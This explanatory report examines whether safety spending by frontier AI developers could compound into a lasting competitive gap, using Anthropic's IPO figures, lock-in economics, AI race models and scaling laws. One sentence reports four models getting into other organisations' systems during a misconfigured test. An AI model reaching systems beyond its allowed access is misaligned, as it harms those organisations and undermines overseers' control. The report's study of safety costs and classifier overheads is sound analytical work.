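# Can a small AI safety cost grow into a large competitive gap? Increasing returns, reinvestment and lock-in among AI developers

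## How could a small safety cost grow into a large gap?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable AI models at any given time. They compete for the same customers, investors and chips. Each also spends something to make its models safer. It tests them for dangerous abilities, protects them against theft and misuse, and sometimes delays a release until the protections work. A rival that spends less on safety has more left for everything else. That difference may stay small, or it may grow with each new model.

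Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filing shows how the business works. The company sells access to its models. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of the text, code or images that a model reads and writes, while individuals can take a monthly subscription (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but the others can cut their bills by using Claude less.

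The largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that train the models and run them for customers. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 and $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs. Tom's Hardware estimated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that at most 27% of that compute served customers and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. So most of the compute spending is an investment in later models. That investment depends on more computing power in training still making models better, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) confirms that it does.

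The money for that bet comes from customers and investors. Anthropic (2026) raised about $93.5 billion before fees in its public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. It will need the money because developers book compute years ahead. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) added up seven of the company's compute contracts to $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, regardless of customer demand.

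### The three forms of a safety cost

A safety cost is whatever a developer gives up in compute, time, money or product quality to make its AI systems safer. Money mostly buys compute or staff time, so the cost affects competition in three forms: a share of compute, a delay, or a weaker or more restricted product. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) offers terms that help distinguish them. A system is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or run than its competitors. It is date-competitive if its makers can have it ready sooner than the others, or not much later, and performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as the best system available.

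Using a share of compute for safety work weakens a developer's cost-competitiveness. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and says that customers want more of it than there is, so chip time used for a safety test can't be used to train the next model or earn revenue. Outsiders cannot tell how large the share is, and the breakdown by Tom's Hardware has no separate line for safety work.

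A delay weakens date-competitiveness. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved its protections against theft, according to The Indian Express's report on the prospectus. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after four of its models got into other organisations' systems during a misconfigured test.

The third form, a weaker or more restricted product, reduces performance-competitiveness, at least for the customers it affects. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such filters will also block some harmless questions from biologists. Restrictions can also reduce sales more directly. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from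 customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Adding the third-quarter figure of $16.96 billion in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) to the first-half total gives revenue of about $33 billion for those months, of which these customers contributed roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is a rough upper limit on the revenue Anthropic would have lost by enforcing its safety rules instantly and perfectly, because some of these customers broke commercial terms that have little to do with safety, and others might have stayed and complied.

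Which form of safety cost hurts a developer most depends on the kind of contest. Kokotajlo sketched two extremes. In one, some level of ability sets off very rapid self-improvement, and the first project to reach it gains a decisive advantage. A project that takes 100 days longer loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In the other, AI systems take over the economy gradually, over decades, so delays hardly matter and the best combination of price and performance wins. Developers can also trade one form of cost for another, for instance by buying extra chips to shorten a delay.

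A rival can avoid much of this cost. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, which means few leading developers avoid the cost entirely. Only the difference between two firms' safety costs affects the competition between them.

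### The alignment tax and the claim that it compounds

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, call this cost the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. In *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, markovial and Dakara define it as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. It includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. They describe two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

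According to markovial and Dakara, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to pay it, which means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and do not deploy a system until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that developers already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align, until the extra cost is low enough that developers will bear it. The second approach reflects a worry about competition. A participant in *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summed up Christiano's aim as AI that is aligned and competitive enough to become widespread.

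A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Three kinds of competitiveness* set a target of no more than 10% overhead for a particular alignment method. Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in half a year. A 10% overhead on that would be about $0.6 billion, or less than 4% of its revenue. Anthropic could easily absorb that, since its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026.

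Pessimists argue that such arithmetic is misleading because losses compound in a competitive market, so even a small tax eventually decides the outcome. Kokotajlo gave a version of this argument for a world in which aligned and unaligned AI systems compete. In his version, at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by cutting corners that the aligned ones won't, and given enough time, minor differences in performance and cost will outweigh differences in luck. He doubted part of the argument himself, because the gains from cutting corners may be small and would then matter only where competition over cost and performance is extremely intense.

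His argument is about selection among many designs over a long time. It applies to two companies only if losing a little in one round makes the next round harder. That premise is weak in most industries. A bakery with costs 3% above its neighbour's earns less every year, but its bread does not get steadily worse than the neighbour's. For an AI developer, the premise is more plausible. If a careful firm's model comes out late or slightly weaker, the firm may win fewer customers and attract less investment. It then buys less compute, and its next model comes out later or weaker still. Anthropic tells investors that it must keep releasing more capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models and so hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless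 its models come to improve their own successors, and as a refusal to slow down alone. Companies list many risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages are evidence that Anthropic takes this effect seriously, but little evidence of how strong it is.

### A simple model of the gap

A little arithmetic makes the claim precise enough to test. Take two firms, alike except that the careful developer pays a safety cost with each new generation of models and the rival pays none. Measure the gap between them in weeks, as the time by which the careful developer trails the rival in reaching the same quality. Losses of compute or quality convert into weeks, roughly, if one asks how long the careful developer would need to make them up. Then:

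*next generation's gap = feedback strength × today's gap + new safety cost*

The feedback strength is the fraction of today's gap that carries over into the next generation, excluding any new safety cost. At 0.5, half of the lag disappears by the time the next models arrive, perhaps because the follower has copied the leader's discoveries. At 1, the whole lag persists, so a firm that starts a week late is still a week behind in the next generation. Above 1, the lag grows with each generation, as in the chain from lost customers to lost compute.

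Suppose the safety cost is one week per generation and the firms start level. After the first generation, the gap is one week whatever the feedback strength. At a feedback strength of 0.5, the gap then grows to 1.5 weeks, then 1.75, and levels off at two. It levels off there because the careful developer regains half of the two-week gap each generation, which offsets the week lost to the new safety cost. For any feedback strength below 1, the gap settles at the safety cost divided by (1 − feedback strength), so a strength of 0.9 gives a gap of ten weeks. At 1 or above, the gap keeps growing.

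| Gap in weeks after | Feedback 0.5 | Feedback 0.9 | Feedback 1.0 | Feedback 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 generations | 1.75 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 generations | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 generations | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| 20 generations | 2.0 | 8.8 | 20.0 | 57.3 |
| In the long run | 2 | 10 | no limit | no limit |

In the table, the gaps for feedback strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only about four days after three generations, far less than the ordinary scatter of release dates, even though the gap eventually levels off at 0.9 and keeps growing at 1.1. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from a short record of who was ahead and by how much, so it is worth examining the mechanisms one at a time. Even in the runaway case, the gap grows more slowly than readers might expect from the word "compounding". If a generation lasted six months,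 the gap would take five years to reach sixteen weeks.

When feedback strength is near 1, it matters more than the size of the safety cost. Halving the cost halves the gap at which the firms settle, but raising feedback strength from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles that gap, from ten weeks to twenty. Above 1, the gap keeps growing even if the careful developer stops incurring the safety cost. If it stopped after ten generations, the gap would shrink from 6.5 weeks to 3.8 over the next five generations at a feedback strength of 0.9, but grow from 15.9 weeks to 25.7 at 1.1.

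Above 1, any lag would grow, whatever its cause. A failed training run or an unpopular release would do as much harm as a safety test that caused the same delay. A developer in such a market has good reason to worry about a one-week safety delay, but more reason to worry about a bad quarter.

The model's biggest simplification is that it holds feedback strength constant. Customers may not notice a two-week lag but may leave over a six-month one. Feedback strength would then be below 1 for small gaps and above 1 for large ones, and a firm could live with a safety cost for years until one bad delay made the gap large enough to keep growing on its own. Feedback could also weaken as the gap grows, because a firm that is far behind has more to copy. Economists have worked out conditions under which a leader pulls away or a follower catches up, and their results do not all agree.

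A level penalty keeps a developer a fixed proportion behind its rival, say 5%, while both improve at the same rate. A growth penalty slows the developer's rate of improvement, so it falls further behind each year. If the rival doubles some measure of quality every year and the careful developer multiplies it by only 1.9, the careful developer is 5% behind after one year, 23% after five and 40% after ten. A steady safety cost ends up as a level penalty if the feedback strength is below 1, and acts as a growth penalty if it is 1 or above. A constant compute penalty, the case developers worry about most often, can be either.

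The dispute over the alignment tax therefore depends on what raises or lowers the feedback strength. Revenue that buys compute, investors who back the leader, data from users, customers who find it hard to switch, and models that help to build their successors could all raise it. Imitation and falling prices lower it. The effect of reputation is less clear. If customers pay more for a model they trust, or stay with its developer when a release is late, part of the safety cost comes back as revenue, and the feedback may even favour the careful developer.

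## When does economic theory predict that a leader pulls away?

Economists studied whether leads grow or fade long before AI models were sold commercially. Some of their models focus on customers, who may prefer whatever other customers already use. Others focus on firms and compare how hard the leader and the follower try. Most give one condition under which a gap widens and another under which it closes, so each is in effect a theory of what determines the feedback strength.

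### Customers who follow other customers

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance can tie an economy to one technology even if a rival would have served it better. He had already set out the mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Customers choose one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and then keep what they chose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adoption improves the technology, which raises the payoff for the next customer who takes it. With made-up numbers, the payoffs might look like this:

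| Customer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 5 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Prefers B | 5 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

While the two are close, all customers take their favourite, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. If chance puts A three adopters ahead, a customer who prefers B gets 6 extra from A's larger following and loses only 5 by giving up B, so this customer takes A too. The lead grows to four, which gives every later customer even more reason to choose A, and the market is locked in.

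With these numbers, lock-in takes nine customers on average, and A and B start out equally likely to win. A one-customer lead raises A's chance of winning to two-thirds, and a two-customer lead raises it to five-sixths. Weaker increasing returns delay lock-in but don't prevent it. If each adopter adds 0.4 to the payoff instead of 2, one side needs a lead of 13, which takes 169 customers on average.

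The winning technology need not be the better one. Suppose all customers are alike, technology A is worth 10 to the first customer and gains 1 with each adopter, and technology B is worth 8 and gains 3. The first customer takes A, and so does everyone after, because B improves only when someone adopts it. After ten adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 38 if those customers had chosen it. By then, a small subsidy for B would not change anyone's choice.

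This result requires payoffs that keep rising with adoption. If payoffs fall as more people join, as happens when demand for a popular technology raises the price of its inputs, customers move back to whichever technology is behind and the market splits evenly. If payoffs rise and then level off, both technologies can survive. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut a price, invest in improvements or copy the other technology. He noted that patented and secret techniques fall outside his model. AI models are secret techniques with owners, and their customers often pay by use and can switch the next day. Arthur's mechanism therefore fits a technical standard better than it fits competition between two AI developers, although customers who build their work around one model bring that competition closer to his case.

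### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop its type bars from jamming, and Remington put the machine into production. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs had already eliminated the jamming. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rival designs began to offer QWERTY as well.

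David traced this to touch typing, which typists began learning on Remington's layout in the late 1880s. He identified three conditions: the typist's skill had to match the machine, each layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

He also believed that the market had settled on the wrong layout. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on a keyboard that August Dvorak had helped to patent in 1932. The retraining reportedly paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's tests badly controlled, suspected that Dvorak had a hand in them, and pointed to a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration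 in which retraining was not worth its cost. David was still defending his case in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, went further than Liebowitz and Margolis and judged the layout and its foreign variants to be efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

A 2009 laboratory test also went against David's account. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for participants who would stay with an inferior product over time and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But participants in a laboratory don't have years of practice to lose by switching, and in David's account that practice kept the keyboard layout in use.

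The critics' more lasting contribution was to separate three kinds of path dependence, meaning the influence of past events on present outcomes. Liebowitz and Margolis did this in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995). In the harmless kind, the starting point matters but the result is as good as any other. In the regrettable kind, people chose sensibly with what they knew but later regretted it. Only in the avoidable kind could people have known better and done better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that this last kind rests on implausible assumptions, and tested this on video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale before VHS but lost because VHS tapes recorded for longer.

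If customers abandoned a careful developer and learned the value of its precautions only after an accident at its rival, that would be the regrettable kind of lock-in, and a well-functioning market could produce it. The critics dispute whether markets lock in to bad products, but they do not deny that QWERTY won early and stayed, so David's three conditions remain a fair guide to when a lead lasts.

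### Who tries harder, the leader or the follower?

Once firms can invest, the outcome depends on which has more to gain from investing. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms that compete indefinitely. The gap between them changes with luck and with the difference in their efforts. Suppose the firms earn 8 each when they are level, but a firm one step ahead earns 12 and its rival earns 6. The leader would lose 4 if the gap closed and the follower would gain only 2, so the leader tries harder and the gap tends to widen. Now suppose the leader earns 9 and the follower 5. The follower would gain 3 if the gap closed and the leader would lose only 1, so the follower tries harder and the gap tends to close.

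When one firm takes the lead, the firms' combined profit rises from 16 to 18 in the first example but falls to 14 in the second. Budd, Harris and Vickers found that the gap between firms generally drifts in whichever direction raises combined profit, though the cost of effort and some other effects can outweigh this.

Their rule implies that the leader has the stronger reason to press on when being level would mean a price war. If two developers sell nearly identical models, a price war leaves little profit for either, so their combined profit is higher when one is clearly ahead. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described such a market in November 2024, when many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. If the developers serve different customers, one selling mainly to programmers and the other to the general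 public, both profit from being level and the follower has the stronger reason to catch up.

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and Market Dominance*, found a force that favours the leader more directly. An improvement that makes each sale more profitable is worth more to a firm with more sales. If the leader has 60% of the customers and the follower 40%, the improvement is worth 1.5 times as much to the leader. The leader therefore invests more and takes more customers, which reduces the follower's gain from investing. The gap widens as long as progress costs the leader no more than it costs the follower.

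The gap can close if each improvement costs the leader more than the follower, because the follower can imitate what the leader has to discover. On the same rough arithmetic, the 60/40 leader keeps its advantage until its improvements cost 1.5 times as much as the follower's. At a split of 52 to 48, the advantage is smaller, and a cost difference of about 8% cancels it. Athey and Schmutzler also warned that their result can fail when firms plan far ahead.

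Experience can play the same role as investment in these models. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modeled two firms quoting prices to buyers who arrive one at a time with unpredictable tastes. Each sale lowers the seller's production costs until there is nothing left to learn. They showed that if the firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances rise as its lead grows. They could not guarantee either result for firms in between.

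Once a leader reaches the end of the learning curve, a follower eventually matches its costs, provided the follower survives and some buyers keep liking its product. By then the leader learns nothing from further sales, while each sale the follower wins still lowers the follower's costs. In AI, the end of the curve may keep moving away, because each new generation of models gives developers something new to learn.

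*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) models firms that lose know-how as well as gain it, for instance when skilled staff leave. In its simulations, forgetting can make firms more unequal, even though the leader has more to forget. Without forgetting, both firms eventually learn everything and the gap disappears. With moderate forgetting, a leader that sells often replaces what it loses, while a follower that sells seldom forgets as fast as it learns, so the gap can last indefinitely. If forgetting is very fast, neither firm builds up much know-how. In some cases, the same costs and customers can lead to several outcomes, including near-equality and the dominance of one firm, depending on how each firm expects the other to price.

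AI developers probably forget quickly by this standard. Their researchers move to competitors, and an old model loses much of its value when a better one appears. This would erode a leader's position if the follower could replace lost know-how as easily as the leader, by hiring from the leader or studying its products, but the lead persists if only the firm with the most customers can afford to replace it.

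### How many firms can a growing market hold?

A careful developer can also fail without any rival pulling steadily away, if the market has room for only a few firms and the developer is not one of them. AI's rapid growth might make room for more. If each firm's fixed cost stayed at $1 billion, a market with $100 billion in annual sales could support ten firms under a standard model of competition, and a market ten times larger could support 31.

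John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this may not happen. In some industries firms choose their fixed spending, because research or advertising makes buyers willing to pay more. Economists call such costs endogenous sunk costs: sunk because a firm cannot recover them, endogenous because competition determines their size. When the market grows, each gain in quality brings in more money, so firms spend more to achieve it, and the extra spending uses up the room that growth would have made for new firms. In a simple version of his model, the number of firms *N* that can cover their costs satisfies

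*N + 1/N − 2 = β/2*

where *β* measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. At a *β* of 4, doubling quality costs 16 times as much. *N* then comes to about 3.7, so three firms survive, whether customers spend $10 billion or $10 trillion. The size of the market does not appear in the formula at all.

Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated where firms advertised little, but a few firms kept a large share of even the biggest markets where they advertised heavily. *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) extended the argument to research spending, with the exception that a large market can hold many specialised firms if research for one group of customers is of little use for serving another.

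The surviving firms in this formula are identical, so it does not predict that any of them pulls away. It predicts that a careful developer must match spending that rises as the market grows. A safety cost of a few percent would matter little to a firm that can easily stay in the market, but could matter a great deal to one that barely survives.

Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, look like a strong case for Sutton's argument. Korinek and Vipra note that training one is a large fixed cost, while answering one more request costs little, so economies of scale lower the cost per customer as customers multiply. There are also economies of scope, because one model can write code, edit text and plan a holiday, which weakens the exception for specialists. Spending on computing power for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year over fifteen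 years. As the required investment rises, a market of a given size supports fewer developers and moves towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether it or the required investment would grow faster. Sutton's theory suggests that the two are linked, since developers spend more largely because they expect a larger market.

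Korinek and Vipra also examined whether the market could tip, as the markets for online platforms did when years of costly competition left one or a few survivors. They found that network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as others join, are weak, since a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else signs up. Data from users helps, but it is not the main source of better models. Customers' tendency to stay with the product they already use is a stronger cause. They added a cause specific to AI: a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. That would let the leader pull further and further ahead, provided that progress does not become harder too quickly.

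In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, but by November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. This is good evidence that followers could match a level of quality the leader had already reached. It is weaker evidence against tipping, because the platform markets were also crowded before most competitors ran out of money.

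### What the models of AI racing assume

Formal models of an AI race mostly assume an answer to when a leader pulls away, and study whether competition makes firms take too much risk. In some of them, including one that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn published in 2026, each firm makes a single decision, so a lead has no later round to carry over into.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause up to a top speed that is the same for both. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm is beyond that level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more when its own models improve and less when its rival's do.

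With the profit settings from one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm that is 0.1 units of capability ahead earns about 35% more than its rival. But the extra profit does not buy faster progress, because development in their model costs nothing and both firms have the same speed limit. If both race, the gap stays the same, and it shrinks only when the leader slows down. The model in effect fixes the feedback strength at 1, so a developer that pauses while its rival races loses a fixed proportion of its profits from then on.

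The assumption shapes their conclusions about slowing down. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is higher, both can sustain a slower pace because each knows that the other would start racing if it sped up. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then races again, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, because the temporary reduction in risk almost makes up for the lost lead. They chose the settings to illustrate the trade-off, so the figure is not an estimate of what a real developer would lose by slowing down.

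Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months, and the safe level rises at half the top speed. By racing in secret, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react, and under the model's assumptions it keeps that lead. If revenue also paid for faster progress, the lead would keep growing after the rival found out. Firms would then be more tempted to cheat, and agreeing on a slower pace would be harder than Fudenberg and Koh suggest. If followers could catch up easily, the secret lead would fade and restraint would be easier to sustain.

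## Does a constant compute penalty produce a fixed gap or a widening one?

Economic theory leaves open how much of a shortfall in one round carries over into the next. For compute, researchers have measured part of the answer by training hundreds of models with different amounts of compute, recording how good each one became, and fitting formulas called scaling laws. We can use these formulas to work out how much model quality a developer loses by training with 10% or 20% less compute than its rival.

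### How error falls as compute grows

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, a stage that developers call pretraining. Researchers score it by its loss, a number that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as a power of training compute *C*:

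*loss = (K / C)^0.05*

*K* is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the top of their range, but they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

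Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. To test this they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, on the same compute budget. Their formula has a separate term for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

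*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

The 1.69 is the lowest loss any model can reach, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. More compute can reduce only the rest, the reducible error.

Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and got a different fit, with a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The original team confirmed that the fits differed because its fitting software had stopped too early. If a developer divides its compute in the best way between a larger model and more text, the corrected exponents imply that reducible error falls as compute to the power −0.18, so halving it takes roughly 50 times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the same general form, a floor plus a power of compute, but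 with a slope that differs from one range to another. The exponent was measured over a limited range and could change at larger scales.

### From a share of compute to a lag in days

Suppose the careful developer always trains with a share *s* less compute than its rival, and both use the same methods. Their reducible errors are then

*rival: A × C^(−α)*

*careful developer: A × ((1 − s) × C)^(−α)*

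The ratio of the second line to the first is (1 − *s*)^(−*α*). The compute *C* cancels out, so the ratio stays the same however large the models become. With a 10% share and an exponent of 0.18, the careful developer always has 1.9% more reducible error than its rival. Giving up a constant share of compute therefore produces a fixed relative gap, while the absolute gap shrinks because both errors are falling towards the same floor.

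A 1.9% difference in reducible error means little to a customer, so it helps to convert it into time. If compute grows by a factor *G* each year, the rival had the careful developer's present amount of compute at some earlier date, and the time since then is the lag:

*lag in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(G)*

With *G* at 5 and *s* at 10%, this is 0.105 divided by 1.609, or 0.065 years, which is 24 days. The formula does not include the exponent or the floor, and it holds for any relationship in which more compute gives a better model, provided the relationship is the same for both firms.

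The previous generation's lag doesn't appear either, so compute alone gives a feedback strength of zero in the gap model from the start of this report. Each of the careful developer's models is 24 days behind the rival's, and if the developer stopped incurring the compute penalty, its next model would be level. The gap can accumulate only if something other than compute carries it from one generation to the next.

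The assumed growth rate is consistent with recent figures. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Across that interval, the delay from a 10% compute penalty varies only between about 21 and 28 days.

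Better methods shorten the lag. If developers learn to reach the same quality with a third of the compute each year, their effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by efficiency, grows 15 times a year instead of 5. A 10% share then costs 14 days. Estimates of this software progress differ widely:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
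- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50, and about 9 times among the models with the most efficient methods.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from early 2026, offers a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, but it tracks how fast the cheapest model at an already reached level gets cheaper, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

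The disagreement matters less than it seems because the formula takes the logarithm of growth. Across Epoch AI's full interval for growth, giving up 10% of compute sets a developer back by 7 to 17 days.

| Share of compute given up | Lag if compute grows 5x a year | Lag with 3x software progress (15x) | Lag with 10x software progress (50x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| 10% | 24 days | 14 days | 10 days |
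| 20% | 51 days | 30 days | 21 days |
| 50% | 157 days | 93 days | 65 days |
| 90% | 522 days | 310 days | 215 days |

These lags are small compared with a year of progress in the field. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmark scores, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a 24-day lag equals about one point.

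The last row of the table roughly describes some real companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet open models, which anyone can download and which come largely from Chinese companies, have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag. This fits the formula only loosely, because the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier has grown somewhat, and the followers can partly make up for it by training on the output of the leaders' models. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

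### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Developers no longer rely on pretraining alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage in its o3 model as in o1, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their own experiments used over 400,000 hours of chip time, and the results followed an S-shaped curve better than a power law. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off at a ceiling:

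*share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)*

Here *M* is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a firm with 10% less compute than its rival achieves 2.6 percentage points less of the possible gain when the rival uses *M*, but only 0.9 points less when the rival uses ten times *M*. The effect of a compute penalty in reinforcement learning thus shrinks as both firms approach the ceiling.

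Researchers have not settled on the shape of the curve relating compute to scores. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to 63 models, all from one family and trained on mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. It fitted both to the early part of two training runs, then tested them as compute nearly doubled. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Under the simpler rule, losing a fixed share of compute lowers the score by a fixed number of points. The lag in days is the same under all three rules if both firms are on the same curve.

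Two firms may not have the same performance ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues made the final step of the model's calculations more precise, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61% of problems solved. No plausible compute penalty would lower performance that much, so a firm with a slightly better recipe could easily overcome a 10% disadvantage in chips.

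Reinforcement learning does not erase a shortfall in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss closely predicts its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, better than it predicts the score before reinforcement learning. Some of the evidence comes from very small models, so the finding may not carry over to frontier models.

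A weaker model can also narrow the gap by spending more compute when it answers. If the rival's model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and the careful developer's in 9%, the rival has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The careful developer needs about eleven attempts to match that, which raises its running costs by about 11%. This works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, as with code that can be tested. Extra attempts also help less on some problems. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues' base model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and solved only 34% of the problems even with 1,024 attempts at each.

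### What safety measures have cost in compute

The shares so far are assumptions, but Anthropic has published the compute overhead of one safety measure. Its classifiers are additional models that watch conversations and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figures for three designs:

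| Design | Extra compute to serve customers | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Classifier that reads both sides of a conversation, an intermediate step | 50% | not given |
| Two-stage system, January 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% refused |

The two-stage system uses so much less compute because it starts with a probe, a simple test on signals that the model already computes as it writes. Only the conversations that the probe flags go on to the more compute-intensive classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, reports that the first generation's overhead limited how far it could be deployed.

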